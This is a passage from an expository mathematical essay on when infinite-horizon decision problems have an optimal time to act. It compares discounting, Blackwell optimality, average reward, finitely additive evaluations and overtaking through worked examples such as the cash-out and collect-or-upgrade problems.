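When the agent faces a cost rather than a reward, discounting can even create a procrastination problem. Suppose the agent must eventually do a chore that costs 1 whenever it is done. Without discounting, every date is equally good. With β = 0.99, the discounted cost is 1 if the agent does the chore now, about 0.37 if it waits until period 101, and almost zero if it waits long enough. Each delay lowers the cost, but the only policy with zero cost is never doing the chore, which violates the requirement. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives a similar example in which an agent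 must reach a target with probability 1. Waiting costs nothing, and the move that leads to the target is costly. If the agent makes that move with the same positive probability in each period, it reaches the target with certainty, however small that probability is. Lowering the probability brings the expected discounted cost closer to zero, so no policy that meets the requirement is optimal.

### Letting the discount factor approach 1

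The best date depends on β, so one might look for a policy that is best for every sufficiently patient agent. Blackwell proposed this standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies this standard in two-player games, with decision problems as the one-player case. It defines the Blackwell threshold as the smallest number such that every policy optimal for some discount factor above it is also Blackwell optimal.

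With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy always exists. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the discounted value of each from a given starting state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor β. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely often, so the ranking of the policies stops changing after the last crossing before β = 1. The range of discount factors therefore divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy (Pitera and Stettner, 2026, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*). The policy for the last segment is Blackwell optimal.

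In the bounded cash-out, acting in period n is optimal only for discount factors β from 1 − 1/n² to 1 − 1/(n+1)². For period 9 this interval runs from about 0.9877 to 0.99, and for period 99 from about 0.999898 to 0.9999. There are infinitely many of these intervals, and they get arbitrarily close to 1. No policy is Blackwell optimal, because none stays optimal for every β close enough to 1. As β approaches 1, the optimal period grows without bound and the optimal policies converge to never acting, which is the worst policy for every β.

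A deadline would restore the last segment. If the offer lapses after period N, the Blackwell threshold is 1 − 1/N², and an agent with β above it should wait until period N. The threshold is 0.99 for a deadline of 10 periods and 0.9999 for a deadline of 100. Without a deadline, there is no threshold below 1. Even in finite problems, the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite instances with n states where 1/(1 − threshold) is of the order of 2^(n/3). A threshold this close to 1 matters in practice because the time needed to compute an optimal policy grows with 1/(1−β).

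A problem with infinitely many states can still have a Blackwell optimal policy. For the chore that gets easier each period, never doing it is optimal for every β, so that policy is Blackwell optimal. Pitera and Stettner remark that the usual existence results depend on a finite set of states, and that counterexamples exist for infinite sets without further assumptions about how the system mixes.

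In the bounded cash-out, a policy can still be approximately Blackwell optimal. Acting in period 99 comes within 0.011 of the supremum for every β sufficiently close to 1, and a later date does the same for any smaller margin. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, found a stronger result for a class of robust problems, where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. A Blackwell optimal policy may not exist in these problems because the values of policies oscillate as β approaches 1, but a single policy comes within any positive margin of the optimum once β is close enough to 1. No single date does this in the bounded cash-out, because acting in period n falls short by about 1/(n+1) when β is near 1. In the unbounded cash-out, no date stays within any fixed margin, because the best discounted value grows without limit as β approaches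 1, while acting in period n is worth at most n.

Researchers still use Blackwell optimality as a way of moving between discounted and undiscounted problems. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses it for games with finitely many states. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earns 1, and discounting reduces this reward for each step of reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it succeeds, its value for β near 1 is approximately

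p × (1 − (1−β)(L−1))

When β is close enough to 1, the success rate therefore takes priority, and length only decides between policies that succeed equally often. In experiments on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues shortened the models' answers considerably without reducing their accuracy. Their existence proof assumes a limit on the number of steps and a finite set of policies. If the success rate could keep rising with every additional step, as Ms. C's does, no policy would have the highest success rate, and the preference for short answers would never affect the choice.

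According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), algorithms for tasks that never end often raise the discount factor β towards 1 to approximate a Blackwell optimal policy, although most methods become less stable as β rises. The bounded cash-out has no Blackwell optimal policy, so each increase in β would make the agent cash out later.

Blackwell optimality also doesn't guarantee an optimal long-run average reward when there are infinitely many states. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives a problem with bounded rewards in which a Blackwell optimal policy is not optimal for average reward.

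### Does the discount factor measure anything?

One objection to the dates in the table is that they are determined by the choice of β. If the agent values later rewards as highly as earlier ones, and β is 0.99 only to make the sums converge, then the choice of period 9 is an artefact of the method. Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications the discount factor serves a purely algorithmic purpose and may have no natural interpretation. *EVAL* (2025) calls the discount factor's value "unphysical" in the many learning problems where the real aim is to maximize the total reward.

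Kieran Healy made a similar complaint in the comments on Bertram's post. Another commenter had suggested that economists would cap total utility at some large finite number, which would give the prisoner a date to play. Healy replied that the only reason to impose the cap was to avoid the puzzle. A cap on each payment would not be enough, since the bounded cash-out already has such a cap. A cap on the total of an endless stream of equal days does help, because that total can be finite only if later days count for less. Nicholas Weininger suggested that they might count for less because the prisoner could get used to Hell, so that each day hurts slightly less than the one before.

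A better reply is that β can describe a real risk. The notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the example of a machine that produces a dollar's worth of goods each day and has a probability p of breaking down at the end of the day. Tomorrow's expected output is 1 − p dollars, so the discount factor β is 1 − p. *Death and discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) treats the general equivalence between a discounted problem and an undiscounted one that ends at a random time.

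Suppose the agent in the bounded cash-out doesn't discount at all, but at the end of each period there is a 1 per cent chance that the offer disappears. The offer is still open in period n with probability 0.99^(n−1), so a plan to act then has an expected payment of 0.99^(n−1) × n/(n+1). This equals the discounted value from before, so period 9 is again best. The best period now follows from the chance that the offer disappears, and an agent that waits until period 9 has about an 8 per cent chance of getting nothing. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) uses the same survival probabilities to model how people value delayed rewards.

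Impatience and risk can also combine. Ano (2026), in *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options*, considers an option contract that may end at random, at a constant rate λ. This risk affects the decision of when to exercise the option in the same way as raising the discount rate from r to r + λ.

In the permanent-income problem, the risk makes expected totals finite only if it can end the whole process, including an income the agent has already accepted. If it can end only offers that are still open, accepting at any date again gives an infinite expected total.

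The reply works only if the risk is real and doesn't fade too quickly. Let p(n) be the chance that the offer disappears between period n and the next. By the earlier comparison, waiting is better whenever p(n) is below 1/(n+1)². If p(n) equals this number in every period, every date has an expected payment of 1/2. If p(n) is half this number in every period, each delay raises the expected payment, and the procrastination problem returns even though the agent may lose the offer at any time. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025), which studies rewards that vanish at a random deadline, replaces the deadline with a general survival probability of this kind, so the risk need not be constant.

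When the agent is uncertain about the risk, there can be an optimal plan at the start but none later. One of Bertram's commenters observed that the answer depends on how far one trusts the devil. Suppose the agent considers two possibilities equally likely: the offer will stay open for ever, or it has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each period. The best plan from the start is to act in period 14, with an expected payment of about 0.88. But the longer the offer lasts, the more likely it is to be permanent. An agent that still holds it in period 900 should be almost sure that it is. From then on, each further delay improves the agent's prospects, so no plan is optimal.

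So the risk interpretation works well for offers that really can disappear, as perhaps most real ones can. It doesn't resolve the original puzzle, which stipulates that the devil will keep his offer open forever. An agent who accepts that stipulation and has no preference for earlier rewards has a β of 1. Where the risk is real but hard to estimate, waiting too long can lose much more value than acting too early. An agent that acts in period 9 when β is really 0.9999 gets a value of 0.90 instead of 0.98, while one that waits until period 99 when β is really 0.99 gets 0.37 instead of 0.83.

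### A fixed cost of waiting

Even without discounting, an agent can have a reason to stop waiting if each period of waiting carries a penalty. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies this for an agent that waits to learn. The agent chooses between a reward of known size and one of unknown size, and it receives a noisy measurement of the unknown one at regular intervals. It has to move to a reward to collect it, and moving also carries a penalty. In the paper's simulations, the best policy often delays, especially when the rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small.

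The benefit of another measurement shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the cost of waiting for it stays the same. After j measurements, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j+1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound is close to 0.4σ/j for large j. Wang and colleagues prove that after a certain number of measurements, which can be calculated in advance, no further measurement is worth waiting for. Their theorem requires the cost of waiting for one measurement to exceed an upper limit on the cost of moving to a reward.

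In the paper's worked example, σ is 0.5, waiting for one measurement loses 0.05 in value, and moving to a reward loses at most about 0.025, a difference of about 0.025. The next measurement could still be worth up to 0.027 after seven measurements, but at most 0.024 after eight. That is less than the difference, so the agent can ignore any measurement after the eighth. Eight is an upper limit, and the best policy may well stop sooner.

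By the same reasoning, the bounded cash-out has a best date. If each period of waiting costs 0.01, the agent should act once the next gain, 1/((n+1)(n+2)), is at most 0.01, which first happens in period 9, when the gain is 1/110. In the unbounded cash-out that pays n, each period of waiting adds 1 to the payment. This is more than a fixed cost of 0.01 or even 0.99, so there is still no best date. Discounting at 0.99, by contrast, has the agent act in period 99.

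## Does average reward care when the agent acts?

Discounting makes an agent act by giving later rewards less weight. The average-reward criterion weights every period equally and depends only on the long run. It divides the agent's total reward (or expected total) over the first N periods by N, then takes the limit as N grows. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that Howard studied this average in 1960 because the total may be infinite. Incomes of 0.5 and 0.9 per period both add up to infinity, but their averages are 0.5 and 0.9.

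The running average may never converge. In an example from *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, one state pays 2 per period and another pays −2. The agent stays in the first for 1 period, in the second for 3, in the first for 9, in the second for 27, and so on. Each stay is longer than all earlier stays combined, so the running average swings between about 1 and −1 forever. The lower average (the limit inferior) is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, here −1. The upper average (the limit superior) is the highest such level, here 1. If the running average converges, the two are equal.

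### A single payment disappears

Acting in period 9 of the bounded cash-out pays 0.9 once, which averages 0.009 per period over 100 periods and less than a millionth over a million. The average tends to 0 whenever the agent acts, and it is 0 if the agent never acts. Every policy is therefore optimal under average reward, including never acting, which earns nothing.

A larger payment doesn't change the long-run average. An agent that waits until period one million of the unbounded cash-out receives a million, so its running average is then 1. After a billion periods the average is 0.001, and it keeps falling toward zero. Under this criterion, acting immediately and waiting forever are both optimal, so the agent never has a reason to stop waiting.

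Randomising makes no difference to average reward in the bounded cash-out or in the unbounded one that pays n, but it does in the variant that pays 2^n. If the agent acts with probability 1/2 in each period, its expected total grows by 1 per period, so its expected average is 1. If it acts with probability 1/3 instead, its expected average is infinite. Yet whenever the agent acts, it gets a single finite payment, so its actual long-run average is 0. The results differ because the usual definition of average reward takes the expectation before the limit.

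In the permanent-income problem the payments continue, so the average depends on when the agent accepts. Accepting in period n gives n/(n+1) in every period from then on, and the effect of the earlier zeros on the average shrinks toward zero. If an agent accepts in period 99, its running average is about 0.893 after 1,000 periods and 0.9899 after a million, and it approaches 0.99. An agent that never accepts averages 0.

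These are the same values that the total-reward criterion gave in the bounded cash-out, so again no policy reaches the supremum of 1, and none is optimal. The average reward depends on when the agent accepts, but only because later offers are better. An agent that waits a billion periods without income still gets a higher average if the fraction it finally accepts is slightly higher.

### Climbing ever more slowly

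The collect-or-upgrade problem goes back at least to Sheldon Ross's 1967 Stanford technical report, *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, where he stated it in terms of costs. In state i, staying costs 1/(i+1) and moving up costs 1. If we call state i level i+1 and subtract each cost from 1, we get the rewards used here. Ross also let the agent return to the bottom at a cost of 1, but moving up is always at least as good. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, take the version with rewards from Puterman's 1994 textbook.

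A deterministic stationary policy either upgrades for ever, for an average of 0, or settles at some level k, for an average of 1 − 1/k. Again the supremum is 1 and none of these policies reaches it. But here the agent doesn't have to settle. Suppose it collects k times at each level k before upgrading. At level k it receives k × (1 − 1/k) = k − 1 in k + 1 periods, one of which it spends on the upgrade. By the end of level K it has received K(K−1)/2 in K(K+3)/2 periods, so its running average is

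(K−1)/(K+3)

| Levels completed | Periods | Total reward | Running average | Shortfall from 1 per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 0.692 | 20 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 4,950 | 0.961 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 501,500 | 499,500 | 0.996 | 2,000 |

Level K takes only K + 1 periods out of roughly K²/2, so the running average can't move much within a level. It therefore converges to 1, and the slow climb is optimal. The last column shows a loss that doesn't affect the long-run average. The agent loses 2 at each level compared with an income of 1 in every period, so the total loss grows without bound. But it grows more slowly than the number of periods, so the loss per period shrinks to zero.

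Many other climbs do equally well. The agent could collect k² times at level k, or 2 to the power k times, or begin the climb after a billion wasted periods. The number of collections per level only has to grow without limit. An agent that collects exactly nine times at every level averages 0.9, because it always spends one period in ten upgrading. Average reward thus rules out settling for good and upgrading too often, but it doesn't choose among the climbs that remain. (Overtaking rejects the slow climb, because an agent that wastes fewer periods at the lowest levels stays ahead of it.)

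Xia and colleagues trace the failure of the deterministic stationary policies to a jump at infinity. Policies that settle at ever higher levels have averages approaching 1, but they converge to always upgrading, which averages 0, much as in the devil's offer. Xia and colleagues prove that an optimal stationary policy exists if the set of policies is compact and the average has no such jumps. If collecting at level i instead costs 1/i and upgrading is free, the problem becomes another form of the chore that gets cheaper. The average then has no jump, and always upgrading is optimal.

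Whether some climbs count as optimal depends on whether one uses the lower or the upper average. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, construct a sequence of alternating runs of zeros and ones, with lengths 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. An agent can imitate it by upgrading for 1 period, collecting for 2, upgrading for 6, collecting for 24, and so on. Its running average is about 0.14 after 153 periods, 0.84 after 873, 0.12 after 5,913 and 0.89 after 46,233. The upper average is 1, which would make this policy optimal, while the lower average is 0, the same as for an agent that never collects. The lower average seems the more sensible standard, since the agent's running average keeps falling back toward zero.

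### A counter or a coin

An agent that sees only its level can't tell how often it has collected there, so it needs a clock or a counter for the slow climb. Mayr and Munday (2023), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, analyse a close variant in which either a count of periods or a tally of past rewards is enough. They show that in infinite-state problems in general, an agent maximising the probability that the lower average is at least 0 may need both. If either one is missing, neither randomising nor a finite amount of other memory can replace it.

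In the collect-or-upgrade problem, however, the agent can randomize instead of keeping a counter. Ross noted that a stationary policy is optimal if it upgrades from level k with probability 1/k and otherwise collects. At level k, such an agent collects 1 − 1/k with probability 1 − 1/k, so its expected reward in that period is (1 − 1/k)². It is certain to leave every level eventually, so its level grows without limit, and both its expected reward per period and its average reward approach 1. The agent spends k periods at level k on average, about as many as on the slow climb. The lecture slides' statement that every stationary policy averages less than 1 is therefore true only of deterministic policies.

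Ross also gave a problem in which randomizing between actions is not enough. The agent receives a reward of −1 in each period it spends in state 0 and a reward of 0 elsewhere, so it should stay away from state 0 for as long as possible. From state 0 it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays where it is. In each later state i it can either press on, which takes it to state i+1 or back to state 0 with equal probability, or park, after which it returns to state 0 with probability (1/2)^i in each period. Parking in a higher state keeps the agent away from state 0 for longer on average, but the agent is less likely to get that far.

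If the agent always parks in state i, the average time between payments is 3 − 2^(1−i), which is 2 periods for state 1, 2.5 for state 2 and 2.75 for state 3. Parking further out is always better, but an agent that never parks returns every 2 periods on average, which is as bad as parking in state 1. A stationary policy that randomises averages over these times, so its average time also stays below 3 and it pays more than 1/3 per period. But the agent starts again each time it returns to state 0, so it can park in state 1 for many periods, then in state 2 for even more, and so on, which brings its average cost down to exactly 1/3. The permanent-income agent cannot do this because it never starts again.

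In another example from the lecture slides, every stationary policy, randomised or not, has an average reward of 0. The agent earns nothing as it climbs from state 1, and at any level i it can gamble. With probability 1/(4i²), the gamble traps it in a state where the reward is always 0. Otherwise it earns 2 per period on its way back to state 1, where it can start another round. A stationary policy takes the same risk in every round, so it is certain to be trapped eventually.

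An agent that gambles one level higher each round survives forever with probability 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × …, which equals 2/π, or about 0.64. If it survives, it earns 0 on the way up and 2 on the way down, for an average of 1, so its expected average is about 0.64. Starting at level 100 instead raises the expected average to about 0.9975. No policy reaches the supremum of 1, because every gamble carries some risk and an agent that never gambles earns nothing. For any positive margin, some policy comes within that margin of 1, but it depends on a memory of how far the agent has gone.

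### Very patient agents and the long-run average

With finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy always has the best average, and discounting with a factor close to 1 will find one. For a stationary policy in a finite problem, as Dewanto and Gallagher set out, the discounted value is approximately

average reward/(1 − β) + a constant

If one policy has a higher average reward than another, its advantage in the first term grows without bound as β approaches 1 and eventually exceeds any difference in the constants. A Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every β close enough to 1, therefore also has the best average reward.

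With infinitely many states, a limit of discounted-optimal policies may not be optimal for average reward. In the permanent-income problem, the agent with β = 0.99 accepts in period 9 and averages 0.9, while the one with β = 0.9999 averages 0.99. As β approaches 1, these averages approach the supremum, but the policies converge to never accepting, which averages 0. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, proves that the limit is optimal for average reward if the process can't drift away to ever more distant states and can't split into separate parts. The first condition fails here because an agent that keeps waiting for a better income does drift away.

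In a problem from Ross's report, greater patience doesn't improve the average at all. The agent pays 1 in every period. After n periods it may take a free break of n periods, but after the break it pays 2 per period for ever. If it never takes a break, its average cost is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, paying 1 for ever has a discounted cost of 100. Working for 138 periods, resting for 138 and then paying 2 for ever has a discounted cost of about 87.5, so the agent takes the break, and its average cost is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it works for almost 14,000 periods first, but it still takes the break. For every discount factor below 1, a long enough break lowers the discounted cost, so every discounting agent ends up with twice the average cost it could have had.

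No policy in that problem is Blackwell optimal, since the best time for the break keeps changing as the discount factor approaches 1. But even a Blackwell optimal policy can fail to be average optimal. Flynn gave an example with countably many states and finitely many actions in each, along with conditions under which this can't happen.

A choice between two streams shows how such a conflict can arise. One stream gives a reward of 0.7 in every period. The other, which Bishop and colleagues analyse, gives 0 from period k! up to period 2k! for each k, and 1 at all other times. Its running average gets close to 1 before each stretch of zeros and drops to about 1/2 by the end, so its lower average is 1/2. Multiplying discounted values by 1 − β makes them comparable with averages. On this scale, the uneven stream's discounted value never drops below about 3/4 once β is near 1, because discounting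 always gives some weight to the good periods that follow a bad stretch. The uneven stream is therefore better than 0.7 for every β close enough to 1, and choosing it is Blackwell optimal. The lower average ranks it below the constant stream, at 1/2 against 0.7. The conflict disappears if we use the upper average instead, since the uneven stream's upper average is 1.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows a similar gap for agents that learn. It studies a decision maker such as a seller who sets a price each period and observes a noisy measure of demand. Expected demand is a straight-line function of price, with an unknown intercept and slope. Varying the price reveals more about the slope but gives up some profit now. Once the seller is fairly sure of its beliefs, the information from another experiment is worth too little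 to justify varying prices as much as learning the slope requires. Under the paper's regularity conditions, any policy with a positive chance of learning the true line is suboptimal for every discount factor below 1.

The long-run average leads to the opposite conclusion. The seller's regret is the profit it loses by not knowing the true line from the start. Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy attains the best possible long-run average exactly when its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of periods. The seller can therefore keep experimenting, less and less often, until it has learned the line, and the lost profit disappears from the average. The slow climb has the same structure, with a loss of 2 per level. So a learning rule can attain the best possible long-run average even if every discounting seller would reject it. Whether that counts against the rule or the criterion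 depends on whether the timing of the losses matters, and using average reward assumes that it doesn't.

### When each period counts for nothing

Instead of choosing between the lower and upper average, one can give every set of periods a weight and use these weights to average the rewards. All periods together have weight 1, each single period has weight 0, and if two sets have no period in common, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. Such a weighting is called finitely additive, because the same rule can't hold for infinitely many sets. If it did, all periods together would have weight 0. If the weighting respects frequencies, the odd periods have weight 1/2. The weighted average gives every bounded stream a definite value, even if the stream's running average never settles.

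This doesn't change the verdicts on the bounded cash-out or the permanent-income problem, because a single payment has weight 0 and an income of n/(n+1) from period n on is worth n/(n+1). The verdict on the slow climb could change, because a weighting that puts all its weight on the periods in which the agent upgrades would value the climb at 0.

*Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a lopsided weighting of this kind to construct a problem with three states and no optimal policy. In every odd period, the agent chooses between receiving 1 now and 0 in the next period, and receiving 0 now and 1 in the next. The numbers of states and actions are finite, so the lack of an optimal policy comes from the weighting, which has two halves.

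One half measures frequency among the odd periods, so the agent does well on it by almost always taking its reward early. The other half puts its full weight on the even periods, and also on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2. Flesch and colleagues obtain it as a limit of weightings that measure frequency within each of these sets in turn. To do well on this half, the agent only has to take its reward late before each multiple of some power of 2, which can be arbitrarily large.

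| Periods in which the late reward arrives | Share of choices that are late | Value from odd half | Value from even half | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every even period | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Multiples of 8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Multiples of 1,024 | 1/512 | 511/512 | 1 | 1,023/1,024 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the agent takes its reward late in a fraction ε of its choices, spaced in this way, the policy is worth 1 − ε/2. This value rises toward a supremum of 1 as late choices become rarer. But if the agent takes its reward early with frequency 1, the policy is worth only 1/2.

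No policy reaches 1. A period is good here if the agent's expected reward in it exceeds 1/2. A policy worth 1 would need the good periods to have full weight in both the odd half and the even half. The expected rewards in each odd period and the one after it add up to 1, so the two can't both be good. If a positive share of the multiples of some power of 2 are good, the odd periods just before them have expected rewards below 1/2, and the policy loses value in the odd half. If that share is 0 for every power of 2, the even half gives the good periods no weight. The argument uses expected rewards, so it also covers randomised policies. The trick behind the slow climb fails too, because an agent that takes its reward late only before periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes late choices with frequency 0, and its policy is worth 1/2.

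The weighting is an odd way to value rewards. Always taking the reward early yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with running totals of 1, 1, 2, 2. Alternating between early and late yields 1, 0, 0, 1, with running totals of 1, 1, 1, 2. The first policy's running total is never lower, yet the weighting values it at 1/2 and the alternating policy at 3/4.

Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, rules this out with a condition he calls the time value of money principle: if one stream's running total is never behind another's, its value must be at least as high. For weightings that give no weight to any single period, the condition means that a stream's value lies between its lower and upper averages. The weighting in the three-state problem violates the condition, since the multiples of 1,024 make up less than a thousandth of all periods but have half the weight. As Flesch and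 colleagues restate his theorem, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all weightings that meet the condition. Any Blackwell optimal policy has this property. In the three-state problem, every policy is worth 1/2 under such a weighting, because the payoffs in each pair of periods add up to 1.

The theorem can fail if there are infinitely many states, as the permanent-income problem shows, or if any single period has weight, as in a two-state example from Flesch and colleagues. In their example, an agent receives 1 per period until it switches, 0 in the period when it switches, and 3/2 in every later period. Its evaluation gives equal weight to the discounted reward (with a factor of 1/2 and weights that add up to 1) and the long-run average reward.

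| Switch in period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted half | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.46875 | 0.484375 | 0.5 |
| Long-run half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Overall value | 1.125 | 1.1875 | 1.21875 | 1.234375 | 1 |

An agent that only discounts at this rate would never switch, and one that cares only about the average could switch at any time. An agent that combines the two criteria wants to switch eventually but always prefers to wait one more period. The overall value approaches 1.25 as the switch is delayed further, but drops to 1 if the agent never switches.

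## Does overtaking single out a best time to act?

Overtaking compares running totals, so every payment counts in full, whereas average reward ignores any single payment, however large. The criterion comes from the economics of growth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Optimal Growth*, it goes back to von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965) and ranks only some pairs of paths.

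Suppose one policy yields rewards u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and another yields v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. If chance plays a part, these are expected rewards. The first policy's lead after T periods is

D(T) = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)

The first policy overtakes the second if the lower limit of D(T) is above zero, meaning that from some date on its lead stays above a fixed positive margin. If the lower limit is zero or more, the first policy is at least as good as the second. A policy is maximal if no other policy overtakes it. Brock (1968), in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in von Neumann Growth Models*, uses "strictly overtakes" for "overtakes" and "weakly maximal" for "maximal".

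### Every date loses to the next one

In the bounded cash-out, an agent that acts in period 9 receives 9/10 and leads an agent that waits until period 10 by that amount for one period. The second agent then receives 10/11 and leads by 1/110 from period 10 on, because neither receives anything more. In general, acting in period n+1 overtakes acting in period n by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), and acting in any period n overtakes never acting by the whole payment n/(n+1). Every policy is therefore overtaken by another, so none is optimal or even maximal.

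Randomising doesn't help. If a policy has some chance q of acting in period n, the agent can improve it by waiting until period n+1 whenever it would have acted in period n. This raises the expected total by q/((n+1)(n+2)) from period n+1 on. For instance, an agent that tosses a fair coin every period gains 1/12 by moving its one-half chance of acting in period 1 to period 2.

The same change rules out the odd policies that were optimal under total reward in the unbounded cash-out. In the variant that pays 2^n, the coin-tossing agent has an infinite expected total, which no policy can exceed. But its expected running total after T periods is T. Moving its probability of acting in period 1 to period 2 raises the expected running total to T + 1 for every T ≥ 2, so the altered policy overtakes the original even though both expected totals are infinite.

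In the permanent-income problem, the agent who waits first has to make up for a lost period of income. Accepting in period n+1 instead of period n costs n/(n+1) in period n and brings 1/((n+1)(n+2)) more in every later period. After T periods, the lead of the agent who waited is therefore

(T − n)/((n+1)(n+2)) − n/(n+1)

The difference between the two agents' totals is zero when T − n = n(n+2), that is, when T = n² + 3n. From the next period on, the agent who waited is ahead, and its lead grows forever.

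| Accept in period n rather than n+1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals are level after period | 4 | 10 | 18 | 108 | 10,098 |

If the process stopped after T periods, the best date to act would be the first n for which n² + 3n is at least T. That is period 9 for 100 periods and period 99 for 10,000, the same dates as with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9999. But an optimal policy under overtaking must do at least as well as each alternative at every sufficiently long horizon, and the best date grows roughly as the square root of T. So each date is again worse than the next, and there is no maximal policy.

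Overtaking also removes the indifference that Whitman found in the devil's offer when there is no discounting. The lead D(T) depends only on differences, so it is the same whether we count days of torment or days of relief. With Gracely's odds, playing on day 10 moves ahead of playing on day 9 after day 108. So Ms. C is not indifferent between the two days, but she still has no best day to play.

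Overtaking is limited because running totals can't include a penalty for never acting. In the example of the chore that gets cheaper, it therefore ranks never acting first, whatever the penalty. This makes no difference in the four running examples, where the running totals already put never acting last or tied for last.

### Exchanging a collection for an upgrade

The collect-or-upgrade problem needs a different argument, because the agent can collect and upgrade in any order. Suppose that at level k a policy collects in one period and upgrades in the next. It receives 1 − 1/k and then 0. If the agent upgrades first and then collects, it receives 0 and then 1 − 1/(k+1). Either way it is at level k+1 after the two periods, and it can carry on exactly as before. The exchange puts it behind for one period, and after that it is ahead forever by

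1/k − 1/(k+1) = 1/(k(k+1))

The slow climb, which collects k times at level k and is optimal for average reward, contains such a pair at every level. At level 2, the agent collects for the last time in period 4 and upgrades in period 5. The table shows the effect of exchanging these two actions.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
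| After the exchange | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lead from the exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

This exchange rules out every policy except those that never upgrade immediately after collecting. Such a policy never upgrades again once it has collected, so it either settles at some level or upgrades forever. Settling at level k+1 overtakes settling at level k, because the extra upgrade gives up 1 − 1/k once and adds 1/(k(k+1)) in every later period. For levels 9 and 10, the running totals are equal after period 89, and level 10 is ahead from then on. Upgrading forever earns nothing, so settling at level 2 overtakes it. Every policy is therefore overtaken by another, and no maximal policy exists.

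The proof also covers randomised policies. If the agent has a positive chance of collecting in some period t and upgrading in period t+1, it can gain on average by swapping the two actions only in those cases. Otherwise, the policy is a lottery over settling at various levels and upgrading forever, and the agent can improve it by replacing one possible level with the next.

Each exchange is an improvement, but an agent that kept making them would ruin its policy. Starting from the slow climb, it could keep moving upgrades ahead of its first collection, so that the initial run of upgrades grew without limit. The policies approach upgrading forever and never collecting. Each one eventually gets ahead of the slow climb, but takes longer to do so than the last.

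### Incomparable policies and endless improvement

An optimal policy can also be missing for a quite different reason. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example with three states, adapted from Denardo and Miller's *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968). The agent makes a single choice in the first state. One action pays 2 and the other pays a fixed amount c. After that the process alternates between the other two states, whatever the agent does, and the two possible streams are

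2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The first stream's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of periods and −c after an even number. For any c between 0 and 2, neither stream is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal.

Neither stream overtakes the other, so both meet the weaker standard of maximality, and an agent can choose either without passing up a better policy. Brock gives a similar example in a small model of an economy, comparing a steady stream of 1/2 per period with 2/3, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The uneven stream's cumulative lead alternates between 1/6 and −1/3. No policy is optimal from that starting point, but the steady stream is maximal.

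The weaker notion doesn't select a date in the bounded cash-out either, because any two dates are comparable and the later one is always better. Period 10 overtakes period 9, for example, so period 9 is neither optimal nor maximal. Collect-or-upgrade may contain pairs of policies that overtaking can't rank, but it still has no maximal policy, because every policy is overtaken by at least one other. Brock mentions a cake-eating problem of David Gale's as another problem with no maximal policy.

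Incomparability can also arise when rewards don't alternate in a fixed cycle. In *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999) constructed a problem without such cycles in which no stationary policy meets a strong form of the overtaking criterion, even when compared only with other stationary policies.

### Averaging the lead

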